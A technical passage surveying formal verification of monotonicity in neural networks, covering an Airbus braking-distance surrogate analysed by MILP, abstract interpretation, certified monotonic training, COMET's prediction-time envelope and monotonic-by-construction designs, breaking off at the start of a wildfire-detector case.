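The main account of the experiment is Vidot's 2022 doctoral thesis, *Vers la certification des systèmes avioniques basés sur l'apprentissage automatique*. It builds on *Formal Monotony Analysis of Neural Networks with Mixed Inputs*, which Vidot wrote with Ducoffe and three others.

The network has 15 inputs, two continuous and 13 discrete. Ten of the discrete inputs describe the aircraft's four brakes. Each brake is in one of five modes, which Airbus experts rank from best to worst as normal (N), altered (A), emergency (E), burst (B) and released (R). For each mode, one input counts the brakes in that mode, and another gives the difference between the left and right sides.

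The estimated braking distance should not fall when the speed rises, when the runway goes from dry to wet, or when the brakes deteriorate. The experiment checks the rule for the brakes. One brake state is worse than another if no brake is in a better mode and at least one is in a worse mode. The estimate for the worse state must be at least as long, with all other inputs equal.

The slope form of monotonicity does not suit this rule, because the deterioration of a single brake changes four inputs at once, and the values in between do not correspond to any real aircraft. For example, if all four brakes are normal and one on the left becomes altered, the count of normal brakes falls from 4 to 3 and the count of altered brakes rises from 0 to 1. The left-right difference also falls from 0 to −1 for normal brakes and rises from 0 to 1 for altered ones.

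Even with one discrete input, a slope of the wrong sign need not be a violation. Let z be 0 for a dry runway and 1 for a wet one, and let the estimate contain the term

> 6·ReLU(z) − 8·ReLU(z − 0.5).

This term rises from 0 to 3 at z = 0.5 and then falls to 2 at z = 1. Its slope is negative between 0.5 and 1, but z never takes a value between 0 and 1. The wet runway gets the longer distance, so the rule holds. Vidot therefore works with pairs of inputs.

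The inputs do not distinguish the two brakes on the same side, so each side has 15 possible states and the aircraft has 15 × 15 = 225. On one side, the second state is equal to or worse than the first in 105 ordered pairs of states. Both sides together give 105² = 11,025 pairs, and removing the 225 pairs of identical states leaves 10,800. Each of these pairs is a deterioration in the brakes, and the network must satisfy monotonicity on it for every value of the other five inputs.

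### The MILP encoding

Vidot turns each check into a mixed-integer linear program and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver. Each ReLU with input s and output r gets a 0-or-1 switch z, as in α,β-CROWN's MILP option, but a single constant M replaces the separate lower and upper limits on s:

> r ≥ 0, r ≥ s, r ≤ M·z, r ≤ s + M·(1 − z).

This is the "big-M" method. M must be at least as large as any value that s can take in either direction.

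A larger M loosens the solver's linear relaxation, which lengthens the search. Suppose s lies between −1 and 2. At s = 0 the real output is 0, but the relaxation allows an output of up to 1 if M = 2 and up to 50 if M = 100. Replacing M with separate lower and upper limits on s reduces this maximum to 2/3. Vidot suggests computing tighter limits with an incomplete verifier first.

A very large M can also make the result wrong. Solvers accept a switch as 0 if its value is within a tolerance of 0, typically about 0.00001. With M = 1,000,000, a unit that is nominally off could output 10.

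To compare two inputs, the program contains the whole network twice. The first copy receives x and the second x′, where x′ has the worse brakes and the same values in all other inputs. The solver then looks for a violation:

> f(x) ≥ f(x′) + ε.

The small margin ε keeps equal estimates from counting as a violation, as the 0.01 hours did in the bearing-life example. The network has 30 ReLUs in its first hidden layer and 29 in its second, so the two copies together need 118 switches.

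An ordinary verifier would stop at the first violation and return "invalid". Vidot then uses the solver to check whether the same range also contains a pair in the right order, with f(x) ≤ f(x′). Each range falls into one of three classes, depending on the results of the two checks.

| Pair in the wrong order | Pair in the right order | Result for the range |
|---|---|---|
| none exists | not needed | the rule holds throughout |
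| exists | exists | mixed |
| exists | none exists | the rule fails throughout |

The solver may also run out of time. The printed algorithm has no branch for this, so a literal implementation would count a timeout on the first question as proof that the rule holds. Treating any range that times out as mixed avoids this error. Vidot reports no timeouts for the braking network.

### Measuring the share of violations

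Vidot uses the term Non-Monotonic Space Coverage for the share of comparisons in which the network breaks the rule. The method divides the input space into cells of equal size, then subdivides only those where the network breaks the rule in some comparisons but not others. This gives a lower and an upper bound on the share.

For example, suppose speed v and weight w both run from 0 to 1, and the estimate for a wet runway minus the estimate for a dry one is v + w − 0.6. The rule fails wherever v + w is less than 0.6, which is a triangle in one corner of the square that fills 18% of the area. A solver that can only classify cells would approach 18% as follows.

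| Grid | Cells checked | Newly found to fail throughout | Mixed | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% |
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0% | 75% |
| 4 × 4 | 12 | 1 | 5 | 6.3% | 37.5% |
| 8 × 8 | 20 | 2 | 9 | 9.4% | 23.4% |
| 16 × 16 | 36 | 12 | 19 | 14.1% | 21.5% |

On the 4 × 4 grid, the rule fails throughout one of the 16 cells, so violations fill at least 1/16 of the square. Five more cells are mixed, and violations could fill almost all of their area, so the upper bound is 6/16. The gap between the bounds is the area of the mixed cells. The solver has found a counterexample in each mixed cell, which decides the cell in the usual sense but doesn't show how much of it breaks the rule.

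At each step t, the general formulas are

> lower bound(t) = lower bound(t − 1) + (cells newly found to fail throughout) / (all cells in the grid)
>
> upper bound(t) = lower bound(t) + (mixed cells) / (all cells in the grid).

Vidot proves that the lower bound never falls and the upper bound never rises. In the example, the mixed cells lie along the sloping edge of the triangle. Halving the width of the cells roughly doubles the number of mixed cells but quarters the area of each, so the gap between the bounds roughly halves.

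### Results for the Airbus network

For the braking network, a cell is a pair of brake states together with a range for each of the other inputs. Vidot first compares all 10,800 pairs of brake states and leaves the other five inputs free. The second step fixes the three remaining discrete inputs, which have 24 combinations. The last three steps divide the ranges of the two continuous inputs more and more finely. The table's counts of checked cells follow from the published bounds and are approximate after the first step.

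| Step | Cells in the full partition | Cells checked | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,800 | 10,800 | 0.03% | 11.57% |
| 2 | 259,200 | 30,000 | 0.45% | 4.11% |
| 3 | 6,480,000 | 240,000 | 1.12% | 1.95% |
| 4 | 25,920,000 | 220,000 | 1.29% | 1.72% |
| 5 | 103,680,000 | 450,000 | 1.39% | 1.61% |

The network therefore breaks the rule in between 1.39% and 1.61% of the space of comparisons. The first step proves that the rule holds for 9,550 deteriorations whatever the other inputs are, and that the estimate always falls for three, which an engineer could examine first. The other 1,247 are mixed.

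From the third step to the fifth, the gap shrinks from 0.83 to 0.43 to 0.22 percentage points. It roughly halves each time, as in the triangle example, because these steps also refine two continuous inputs. A sixth step would probably reduce it to about 0.11 points but would require checking roughly 900,000 more cells, about as many as all five steps together. With more continuous inputs, the number of cells would grow much faster.

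The analysis took less than 10 hours on a laptop with eight cores and 32 GB of memory. It covered a little under a million cells, averaging less than 40 milliseconds per cell. At that rate, checking every cell of the finest partition would take about six weeks, so most of the time saved comes from not revisiting cells the solver has already settled.

The network is also very small, with about 1,400 parameters. Ducoffe gives about 50,000 as a typical size for surrogate models, and exact methods may be much slower at that size. Trying quick bounds first and using the exact solver only where they fail can save time. In Ducoffe's example of an aircraft collision-avoidance network, an incomplete method proved robustness in 74% of 304,000 boxes in 15 minutes, while a complete method needed 198 hours. The gain might be smaller for monotonicity, because bounds on two copies of a network are often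 loose.

The exact encoding also requires piecewise linear activations such as ReLU. Ducoffe notes that engineers who use SCADE, a development tool for safety-critical software, often choose the smooth softsign function instead, which few complete verifiers can handle.

### Urban's analysis by abstract interpretation

In a 2025 talk at Airbus, *(Hyper)Safety Certification of Neural Network Surrogates for Aircraft Braking Distance Estimation*, Caterina Urban, a researcher at the French institute Inria, applies different methods to a smaller braking network. The network is a toy example with 12 ReLUs in four layers. Its six inputs are weight, temperature, altitude, speed, wind and runway slope, each scaled from −1 to 1. The last layer subtracts the estimated distance from the runway length, and the network recommends landing if the result is positive.

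Urban first checks whether a runway of length 2,500 is long enough for every input in the range. Her bounds on the network's outputs give the following bounds on the estimated distance.

| Method | Upper bound on the distance | Property proved |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 5,586 | no |
| Symbolic propagation | 5,586 | no |
| DeepPoly | 3,212 | no |
| Symbolic propagation and DeepPoly combined | 2,165 | yes |

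Symbolic propagation writes each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones, which lets terms cancel, but it starts again with a new symbol after every undecided ReLU. DeepPoly encloses each undecided ReLU between two lines, as α,β-CROWN does, except that the lower line always has a slope of 0 or 1. With a slope of 1, the bounds allow a ReLU to output a negative number, which the symbolic method rules out. The combined method keeps the tighter of the two limits for each unit and uses them in the next layer, so it can succeed where each method fails alone.

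Urban's second property compares two runs that differ only in altitude and requires that both give the same recommendation. The network breaks this rule on a runway of length 1,864. In Urban's counterexample, weight, temperature, speed and wind are at their highest values and slope is at its lowest. With the network weights she prints, the estimated braking distance is 1,656 at the lowest altitude and 1,864.2 at the highest, so the recommendation changes from landing to going around.

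This rule requires the recommendation to be independent of altitude, whereas a monotonicity rule would let the distance grow with altitude. The counterexample is therefore consistent with an increasing response, and a monotonic network could fail Urban's test.

Urban does not check monotonicity, but her printed weights are enough to find a violation. With the slope set to 1 and the weight, temperature, altitude and wind set to 0, the estimated distance falls from 91.0 to 89.8 as the speed rises from 0.348 to 0.365, so the network is not monotonic in speed. This drop could only change the recommendation on a runway between 89.8 and 91.0 long, and the runways in the example are about twenty times longer. A verdict of "invalid" alone would not distinguish this drop from one that mattered.

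To analyze the altitude property, Urban also divides the input space into cells and splits the difficult ones further. The analysis can handle a cell if all its inputs lead to the same recommendation, or if few enough ReLUs are undecided for a more exact backward analysis. With a minimum cell width of half an input's range, interval analysis handled 47% of the space and the combined method handled 91%. With a minimum of a quarter, interval analysis handled 77% to 84%, depending on how many undecided ReLUs Urban allowed, and the combined method handled 100% in about two seconds.

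These percentages measure how much of the space the analysis can handle, not how much of it breaks the rule. The closest equivalent in Vidot's results is the remaining gap of 0.22 points. The running times are not comparable either, because Urban's network has a fifth as many ReLUs.

Refinement is more predictable with MILP. If the rule holds throughout a cell, it holds in every part of it, and an exact solver will confirm this. Splitting can make the bounds looser with DeepPoly and α,β-CROWN. In one of Urban's examples, the bounds on an output are −1,362 and 3,886 for the whole input space, but −2,159 and 4,480 for a small part of it. A narrower range can make the method switch the slope of a unit's lower line, which may loosen the bounds in later layers. The choice of which input to split also matters. Urban's preferred heuristic, ReCIPH, chooses inputs with large coefficients in the symbolic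 expression for the output, so it splits speed and slope before temperature.

### What a bounded share is worth to a certifier

A network that breaks the rule in 1.4% of comparisons does not meet a requirement that its estimate never fall. Vidot accepts this but argues that it need not prevent certification. Certification rules apply to the safety of the whole system, so a component may behave badly in some conditions if the system prevents or mitigates the consequences. His example is runtime assurance, where a simpler, certifiable function takes over when a monitor detects an unsafe situation. Designers could use the list of cells where the rule can fail to decide when to switch to the simpler function. Vidot sees the analysis as partly meeting the objective in EASA's 2021 guidance of verifying a trained model against its requirements.

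He also argues that forcing a network to be monotonic everywhere can make it less accurate, and that a product has to meet other requirements too. Ducoffe's results partly support the point about accuracy. An ordinary braking network had a typical error of 3.3, compared with 445.7 for a monotonic network that Airbus trained never to underestimate the distance. But most of the larger error may be a deliberate safety margin, since an ordinary network that aimed 300 too high had an error of 302.6, so the comparison doesn't show how much accuracy is lost to monotonicity alone.

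For runtime assurance, the cells are more useful than the percentage, but they need some processing because a violation involves two sets of inputs and a monitor on the aircraft receives only one. When the network estimates a shorter distance for the worse brakes, either that estimate is too short or the one for the better brakes is too long. Only the first error is dangerous, but monotonicity alone cannot show which has occurred. To be safe, the monitor would have to reject every set of inputs that is the worse-brakes half of some violation.

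Those inputs could make up much more than 1.6% of the domain. For given values of the other inputs, 1.61% of 10,800 comparisons is about 174. If each violation involved a different worse brake state, 174 of the 225 states, or 77%, would be suspect. The violations probably cluster around fewer states, and Vidot's list of cells has the information to check this. The share of rejected inputs would help a certifier more than the share of comparisons, because it shows how often the backup would have to take over.

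The percentage also depends on which comparisons it includes. Only 600 of the 10,800 deteriorations worsen one brake by one mode. Every larger deterioration is a chain of such steps, so proving the rule for these 600 would prove it for all. If all the violations were among them, the network would break the rule in up to 29% of single steps, although the overall figure would still be 1.6%. The percentage also gives every brake state equal weight, even though aircraft rarely land with several burst brakes.

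Finally, Non-Monotonic Space Coverage does not measure how far the estimate falls, so a drop of one metre counts as much as a drop of 500 metres. Vidot plans to add up the size of the drops over the cells where the rule fails, but an average could hide a rare large one. The largest drop would be more relevant to safety, and the same MILP can find it by maximising f(x) − f(x′) instead of only looking for a violation. For example, if the drop never exceeds 20 metres and the estimate for the better brake state is correct, adding 20 metres to every estimate would keep the estimate for the worse state from falling below the correct distance for the better one. It could still be too short for the worse brakes, so the system would also need a guarantee against underestimating the reference model.

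## Verification during training and prediction: certified monotonic networks and COMET

The braking network breaks its rule in about 1.5% of comparisons, and Vidot's method measures these violations without removing them. Two methods from 2020 use a solver to guarantee that predictions are monotonic. Liu and colleagues retrain a network until a proof succeeds. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, accept a network that breaks the rule and correct its output at prediction time. Their tool, COMET, is short for "counterexample-guided monotonicity enforced training".

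### The slope as a sum of switches

Liu and colleagues use a MILP to find the smallest slope of a network with one hidden layer, where the slope in input ℓ is the sum of aᵢwᵢ,ℓ over the units that are on. Each unit i gets a switch zᵢ that must be 0 or 1, and the solver chooses the switches and a point x in the box to

> minimise a₁w₁,ℓz₁ + … + aₙwₙ,ℓzₙ
>
> subject to sᵢ ≤ uᵢzᵢ and sᵢ ≥ lᵢ(1 − zᵢ) for every unit i.

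Here sᵢ = wᵢ·x + bᵢ is the unit's input, and lᵢ and uᵢ are its lowest and highest values in the box. A positive sᵢ forces the switch to 1, and a negative one forces it to 0. The program contains the network only once and needs no variables for the units' outputs, whereas Vidot's encoding needs two copies of the network and variables for all their units' outputs. If the minimum is zero or more for each chosen input, the network is monotonic.

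For example, suppose a network estimates a distance from speed v and weight w, both between 0 and 1:

> D(v, w) = 2·ReLU(v) − 3·ReLU(v + w − 1.5).

The slope in v is 2z₁ − 3z₂. When v + w is above 1.5, both units are on and the slope reaches its minimum of −1. The solver also returns a point with this slope, and a counterexample lies next to it. At full weight, the estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.6 as speed rises from 0.7 to 0.9.

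If the weight never exceeds 0.5, the second unit never turns on, and the network is monotonic in speed. But the unit's input reaches exactly 0 at v = 1 and w = 0.5, where the constraints allow its switch to be either 0 or 1, so the solver still reports a minimum of −1. Such errors can only make the minimum too low, so a proof of monotonicity is still valid, but an engineer should confirm a reported violation by running the network on two points.

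Liu and colleagues extend the method to smooth activation functions, whose slope varies with sᵢ. They divide the range of sᵢ into intervals and replace the activation's slope on each with its lowest value there, or with its highest value if aᵢwᵢ,ℓ is negative. For example, the slope of the softsign function s/(1 + |s|), which SCADE users often choose, falls from 1 to ¼ between s = 0 and s = 1, so the method would use ¼ on that interval, or 1 if aᵢwᵢ,ℓ is negative. Narrower intervals give tighter bounds but require more switches.

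No encoding makes every network easy to check. Wurm shows that deciding monotonicity for ReLU networks is co-NP-complete, like certifying robustness. In a co-NP problem, a short piece of evidence is enough to confirm a "no", and here that evidence is a counterexample. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any other in the class. Wurm's proof turns a logical formula into a network G(z) that is 0 everywhere if the formula has no solution and reaches 1 somewhere if it has one. It then adds an input t between 0 and 1:

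> M(z, t) = ReLU(G(z) − t).

If G is 0 everywhere, M is also 0 everywhere and therefore monotonic in t. If G reaches 1 at some z, M falls from 1 to 0 at that z as t rises. A program that quickly decided monotonicity for every network would therefore also quickly decide whether any such formula has a solution. This is a worst-case result, and a particular trained network may be much easier to verify.

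### Deeper networks in blocks of two layers

With two hidden layers, each path from an input to the output passes through one unit in each layer and contributes to the slope only if both units are on. The slope therefore contains products of switches, which a MILP does not allow. A new variable p can replace each product z₁z₂, with the constraints

> p ≤ z₁, p ≤ z₂ and p ≥ z₁ + z₂ − 1,

but this takes one new variable per path. Three hidden layers of 20 units have 8,000 paths, and Liu and colleagues expect solvers to fail on a network of this size within an hour. The pair form copes better with depth because it contains no products. For the braking network it needs 118 switches, while the slope form would need 870 path variables.

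Liu and colleagues instead cut the network into blocks of two layers and check each block with the simple MILP. A composition of increasing functions is increasing, so if every block is monotonic, the whole network is too. The limits lᵢ and uᵢ for a later block come from bounds on the outputs of the block before it.

However, a monotonic network may contain blocks that are not monotonic. Suppose the first block computes the function g from the first section, which rises from 0 to 1 and then sinks to 0.5. The second block caps its input h at 0.5:

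> c(h) = ReLU(h) − ReLU(h − 0.5).

The first block fails the check, but the output of the whole network rises to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and stays there, because the cap removes the first block's fall from 1 to 0.5. A failed block therefore doesn't show whether the whole network is monotonic. If the first block fails, an engineer can run the whole network on that block's counterexample to see whether the output still moves the wrong way. A counterexample to a later block consists of intermediate values, which may not correspond to any real input.

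The blocks must also let the network respond freely to inputs that have no monotonicity rule. Liu and colleagues divide the units that connect one block to the next into two halves. One half must respond monotonically to the chosen inputs, while the other has no connection to those inputs and is exempt. This division is a milder restriction on the architecture than forbidding negative weights, but it is still a restriction, despite their claim that the method needs no special architecture.

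### Training until the proof succeeds

To obtain blocks that pass the check, Liu and colleagues add a penalty to the quantity that training minimises:

> prediction error + λ·R.

R is the average squared size of slopes with the wrong sign. Each training step estimates it from 1,024 new random points in the box. After training, the solver checks every block, and the network is finished if they all pass. Otherwise λ, which starts at 1, increases tenfold and training begins again.

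The penalty applies only at the sampled points. The MILP checks the whole box, but solving it at each of several thousand training steps would take far too long.

Liu and colleagues found that the original penalty always left the smallest slope just below zero, so they added a small positive margin b. As printed, their revised penalty squares max(b, −slope), which is constant for slopes above −b and so would not correct small violations. They presumably meant to square max(0, b − slope), which would push slopes up to at least b.

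The loop may never produce a useful network, because a constant output would pass the check and raising λ gives the penalty more weight relative to accuracy. In the two networks that Liu and colleagues plot, the smallest slope generally rose with λ. When a large λ made training fail, they reduced the size of the training steps until it worked.

### Accuracy and verification times

Liu and colleagues tested the method on four datasets. The table compares their certified networks with two alternatives that are monotonic by construction: deep lattice networks, which combine interpolated lookup tables whose entries increase in the required direction, and networks without negative weights.

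| Dataset | Inputs (monotonic) | Certified network | Deep lattice network | No negative weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, reoffending | 13 (4) | 68.8% | 67.9% | 67.3% |
| Loan defaults | 28 (5) | 65.2% | 65.1% | 65.1% |
| Chest X-rays | 4 and an image (2) | 66.3% | 65.4% | 64.7% |
| Blog comments | 276 (8) | error 0.158 | error 0.161 | error 0.168 |

Only the blog network is a regressor. It predicts how many comments a post will receive in the next 24 hours, and its error is measured as root mean square error. The certified network is the most accurate in every row, but usually by a small margin.

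The X-ray result depends on how the image features were trained as well as on the monotonicity method. Liu and colleagues trained the image-processing part of their network together with the rest, while the deep lattice network used fixed image features. When they also kept the features fixed, their network's accuracy fell to 62.3%, below both alternatives. They do not compare any of the certified networks with an unconstrained one, so the table does not show how much enforcing monotonicity reduces accuracy.

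A network can be proved monotonic without a solver if the weights along every path from a chosen input to the output multiply to zero or more. In four of the networks that Liu and colleagues certified, between 28% and 43% of the paths had a negative product. The MILP proved these networks monotonic, which checking the signs of the weights could not have done.

On COMPAS, verifying a two-layer network with 100 hidden units took less than four seconds on a computer with 48 cores. Deeper networks need a check for each block, and all the checks run again after every round of training. Liu and colleagues do not report how many rounds their networks needed, so the total time is unclear.

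### Visiting every linear piece

Polytope traversal, the method of *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks*, checks the slope's sign on every linear piece, or polytope, in the domain. It gives an exact answer for deep networks without using blocks or path variables. The set of active units is fixed within each piece, so the slope there is a product of known matrices, however many layers the network has.

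The algorithm starts at any point in the domain and records the state of each unit as a code, with 1 for on and 0 for off. It then flips one digit at a time and uses a linear program to check whether any point in the domain has the new code. If so, it adds this neighbouring piece to a queue. It repeats these steps for each piece in the queue until the queue is empty. For the function f from the first section, starting between 0 and 1 gives the code 10. Flipping a digit leads to the pieces 00 and 11. The code 01 fails the test because it is the impossible combination.

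In a network with several hidden layers, the algorithm moves through the pieces that the first layer creates and divides each one according to the units in the next layer. The paper proves that this procedure reaches every piece in a convex domain.

In the worst case, the number of codes to check doubles with each added unit, but most codes usually describe no point. The paper's example network, with two inputs and 20 hidden units, has about a million possible codes but only 91 pieces. The algorithm also begins by finding the units that cannot change state within the domain, and it never flips their digits. This helps most in small domains, so the method suits local properties better than global ones.

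The paper checks monotonicity only on that small network, in a box that contains five pieces, one of which has a slope of the wrong sign. Its larger experiments test other properties. On the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, the algorithm had to search up to 10,000 pieces per network to find most of the networks that broke one safety rule. Proving that a property holds can take longer because the algorithm cannot stop early.

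The resulting list of pieces with a wrong slope serves much the same purpose as Vidot's list of cells, but the pieces have exact boundaries. It shows where a small change in an input moves the output the wrong way, whereas Vidot's cells also cover comparisons between distant inputs.

### COMET's monotone envelope

COMET can correct a network without retraining it. It uses a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a logical combination of conditions, here linear inequalities, has a solution. COMET encodes each ReLU as two if-then rules, one for when it is on and one for when it is off. Sivaraman and colleagues chose the solver OptiMathSAT, which can also search for the solution that maximizes a given quantity.

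If the prediction should rise with the chosen inputs, COMET takes each input x that the network receives and searches for the input x′ with the highest prediction among those at or below x in the chosen inputs and equal to x in the others. If f(x′) is greater than f(x), then x′ and x are the worst violating pair with x as the higher input, and COMET returns f(x′). Otherwise it returns f(x). Liu and colleagues use the same maximisation to verify individual monotonicity.

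The corrected predictions form the upper envelope:

> U(x) = the largest f(x′) over all x′ ≤ x in the chosen inputs, with the other inputs equal.

The lower envelope is the smallest prediction over all inputs at or above x. For the function g, with x between −1 and 2, the envelopes are as follows.

| x | Network g(x) | Upper envelope | Lower envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
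| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both envelopes are monotonic although g is not. For the upper envelope, suppose two points x ≤ y have the same values for all inputs without a rule. Every x′ that COMET may use for x is also available for y. A maximum over a larger set cannot be lower, so U(x) ≤ U(y). The argument requires no assumption about f, so it holds for any network.

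Verification can vary the chosen inputs one at a time, but Sivaraman and colleagues show that COMET has to vary them together to compute the envelope. Suppose that, when only one input varies, the highest predictions below the point (3, 5) are 8 at (1, 5) and 9 at (3, 3). The envelope at (3, 5) would then be 9. If the highest predictions below (7, 5) are 8 at (1, 5) and 7 at (7, 2), the envelope would fall to 8 as the first input rises from 3 to 7. A joint search from (7, 5) would also find the 9 at (3, 3).

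Sivaraman and colleagues use whichever envelope has the smaller error on the training data, but in a safety application the direction of the correction may matter more. For braking distance, the upper envelope is the more cautious choice because it never shortens an estimate. For bearing life, which should fall with wear, the more cautious choice is the lowest prediction for any bearing with the same or less wear.

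The envelope also depends on the range searched. If the range of x went up to 3, where g is 0, the lower envelope would be 0 for every positive x. A fall in the output at the edge of the domain, where training data may be scarce, can therefore change predictions far from that edge.

### Retraining on counterexamples

Sivaraman and colleagues also use the solver's counterexamples to improve the network itself. For each training point, they find the worst violating input on each side. The correct outputs for these inputs are unknown, so for a regressor they average the network's predictions for the training point and its two counterexamples, and use the result as the new label for all three. For g at x = 1.5, the predictions are 1 at x = 1, 0.75 at x = 1.5 and 0.5 at x = 2. All three inputs get the label 0.75, which pushes the network towards a flat response there. They recompute the counterexamples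 for each batch of training data so that outdated ones do not distort later training.

Retraining reduced the number of test points with counterexamples by 62% on average but did not always eliminate them. COMET therefore combines the retrained network with an envelope. The table shows mean squared errors for two regression datasets, on car fuel economy and Boston house prices.

| Monotonic input | Test points with a counterexample | Original network | Envelope only | Retraining and envelope |
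|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, weight | 6.4% | 9.33 | 9.19 | 8.92 |
| Cars, engine displacement | 53.0% | 9.33 | 9.63 | 9.11 |
| Houses, number of rooms | 7.9% | 14.37 | 14.19 | 11.54 |
| Houses, crime rate | 16.5% | 14.37 | 14.02 | 11.07 |

The second column describes the original network. Even where more than half of the test points had a counterexample, the envelope changed the error very little. For a heart disease classifier with two monotonic inputs, 98.9% of test points had a counterexample, yet accuracy was 85% with or without the envelope.

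Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that retraining helps because monotonicity keeps the network from fitting noise. Their evidence is limited because they used only three random splits of the data. The original error for cars is 9.33 ± 3.22, so the improvements in the first two rows are well within the variation between splits, though the improvements for house prices are larger. When they chose the network with the fewest counterexamples instead of the one with the smallest training error, its envelope was less accurate than the original network's envelope.

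The final version of *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* adds a test with misleading data. Sivaraman and colleagues duplicated 1% of the data points and altered the copies to violate monotonicity. COMET's error was lower than the original network's in all six regression comparisons. For house prices, with the number of rooms as the monotonic input, the error was 10.23 instead of 12.79.

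### One proof or a solver call for every prediction

The envelope typically adds a few seconds to each prediction. The car network is small, with three layers of 12 units. For larger networks, with up to three layers of 128 units, the times are plotted on a scale that goes up to 120 seconds. For comparison, finding the worst violating pair with both points free took 48.29 minutes for one monotonic input. At three seconds per prediction, COMET would use that much solver time after about a thousand predictions.

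Liu and colleagues' method uses the solver only before deployment, so the finished network runs at its normal speed and needs no other software. The two main criticisms in the NeurIPS meta-review of *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) are the overhead of calling a solver at prediction time and the small datasets. Sivaraman and colleagues answer that the overhead is justified where a violation would cause safety, ethical or legal problems. That may be true of a loan application, where a decision can wait a minute, but a pilot about to land needs a warning sooner.

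A solver timeout also affects the two methods differently. In Liu and colleagues' method, it delays the approval of the network. COMET's guarantee depends on finding the true maximum for every prediction. If the solver finds it for x but stops early for a higher input y, the value it returns for y may be lower than the one for x. The system must then return either an answer without a guarantee or no answer. In an aircraft, the solver would also become part of the onboard software that a certification authority has to approve.

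COMET's main advantage is that it works with any ReLU network small enough for the solver. It does not need the network to pass a check first, and it has no training loop that might fail to finish. It also suits organisations that cannot retrain a model, for instance because they no longer have the training data.

### A provable model with a simple core

*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) is a more recent method that obtains one proof for a finished model but lets most of the model be arbitrarily complex. It adds two simple models to a large network. For each input, these compute a lower and an upper limit for the values in the network's last hidden layer. The combined model clips the large network's values to these limits and passes them through a linear output layer. Because the clipped values always lie within the limits, a proof only has to consider the simple models and the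 output layer.

During training, a MILP solver searches for pairs of inputs that violate the rule for some values within the limits. Training adds a penalty for each violation the solver finds. A final phase adjusts the simple models and the output layer until the solver proves that no violating pairs remain. Each search has a time limit, which doubles if the solver has found neither a pair nor a proof. If the last search still fails, the solver gives an upper bound on how large a violation can be.

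Francobaldi and colleagues tested monotonicity on nine functions of one input, y = x + α·sin(ωx), and obtained a proof for every model. These problems are much smaller than the datasets used in 2020, although the method also handled robustness for a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits.

Monotonicity suits this design poorly because the rule also covers two equal inputs, for which the solver may choose different values within the same limits. Under the constraints that Francobaldi and colleagues give, any gap between the limits that affects the output therefore counts as a violation. A complete proof requires that gap to vanish, up to the solver's tolerance, so the simple models alone determine the prediction. The large network can still contribute when the property is robustness, which permits some change in the output.

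### Networks that are monotonic by construction

Some designs keep a network monotonic whatever parameter values it learns, so they need no solver. Wurm considers this a reasonable response to the difficulty of verification. The simplest example is a network without negative weights, but with ReLU units its output cannot level off after rising. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2025) addresses this weakness by extending such designs to more activation functions, so that they can approximate any monotonic function. It still uses certified monotonic networks and COMET, both from 2020, as baselines.

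A min-max network can also level off. Its first layer computes weighted sums in which the chosen inputs have no negative weights. The second layer takes the maximum within each group of sums, and the output is the minimum of these maxima. Every step preserves monotonicity. For example, the function f from the first section, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays level, is min(max(x, 0), 1).

In 2020 such designs were often less accurate. Sivaraman and colleagues predicted house prices with crime rate as the monotonic input, and measured an error of 25.89 for a min-max network and 11.07 for COMET. More recent designs have closed the gap. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) introduces MKAN, which learns a function for each connection instead of a single weight. It compares MKAN with other monotonic designs, including SMM, a smooth version of the min-max network, on the datasets that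 Liu and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Certified network (2020) | SMM | MKAN (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 69.5% | 69.6% |
| Loan defaults | 65.2% | 65.47% | 65.49% |
| Chest X-rays, trained end to end | 66.3% | 70.1% | 68.7% |
| Blog comments | error 0.158 | error 0.154 | error 0.154 |

The SMM figures for loans and blogs are for a variant called SMM-mini. The 2020 figures come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little, but the newer designs, which use no verifier, do at least as well in every row. Every model in the table is monotonic, so these results do not show how much accuracy the designs lose compared with an unconstrained network.

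A min-max network also avoids the rounding problem that can invalidate a proof about real numbers. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so multiplying by a nonnegative weight, adding, and taking a maximum or minimum all preserve order on a computer, as long as it adds the terms in the same sequence each time. This guarantee does not extend to networks that subtract one rounded value from another, as many certified networks do.

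Most of these designs guarantee monotonicity in individual inputs, so they may not fit a rule that changes several inputs at once. In the Airbus network, one deteriorating brake lowers the count for one mode and raises the count for another. An engineer could replace these counts with the number of brakes on each side that are in mode A or worse, E or worse, B or worse, and R. When brakes deteriorate, none of the new counts falls and at least one rises. A network that is monotonic in all of them by construction would therefore obey the braking rule.

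## A wildfire detector: monotonicity along one line of inputs

A brighter fire changes many pixels of an image, so a wildfire detector has to satisfy a rule about many inputs changing at once. Elbit Systems, an Israeli defence electronics company, has developed such a detector for aircraft and is verifying it with the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. The project's first paper, *veriFIRE* (2022), introduced the system. A later paper, also titled *veriFIRE* (Refaeli, Swisa and colleagues, 2026), reports the results of several thousand queries.

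The detector uses two neural networks. The first searches infrared images for suspicious regions, and the second gives each region a confidence score. The system raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold. The second network receives two images of the same 25 × 25 pixel area, an earlier one without a fire and the current one, for a total of 1,250 input values. Its output is a score, so the monotonicity property has the same form as for a regressor. The score must not fall if the fire becomes more intense and nothing else changes. A violation could make the system miss a fire as it grows, which is more dangerous than a false alarm.

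### One scale factor as the only input

Elbit trains and tests the network on simulated fires. A simulator takes real infrared recordings without fires and adds a target, the pattern of pixel values that a fire would produce. For a background b and a target t, Refaeli and colleagues describe a fire of intensity s as

> L(s) = b + s·t,

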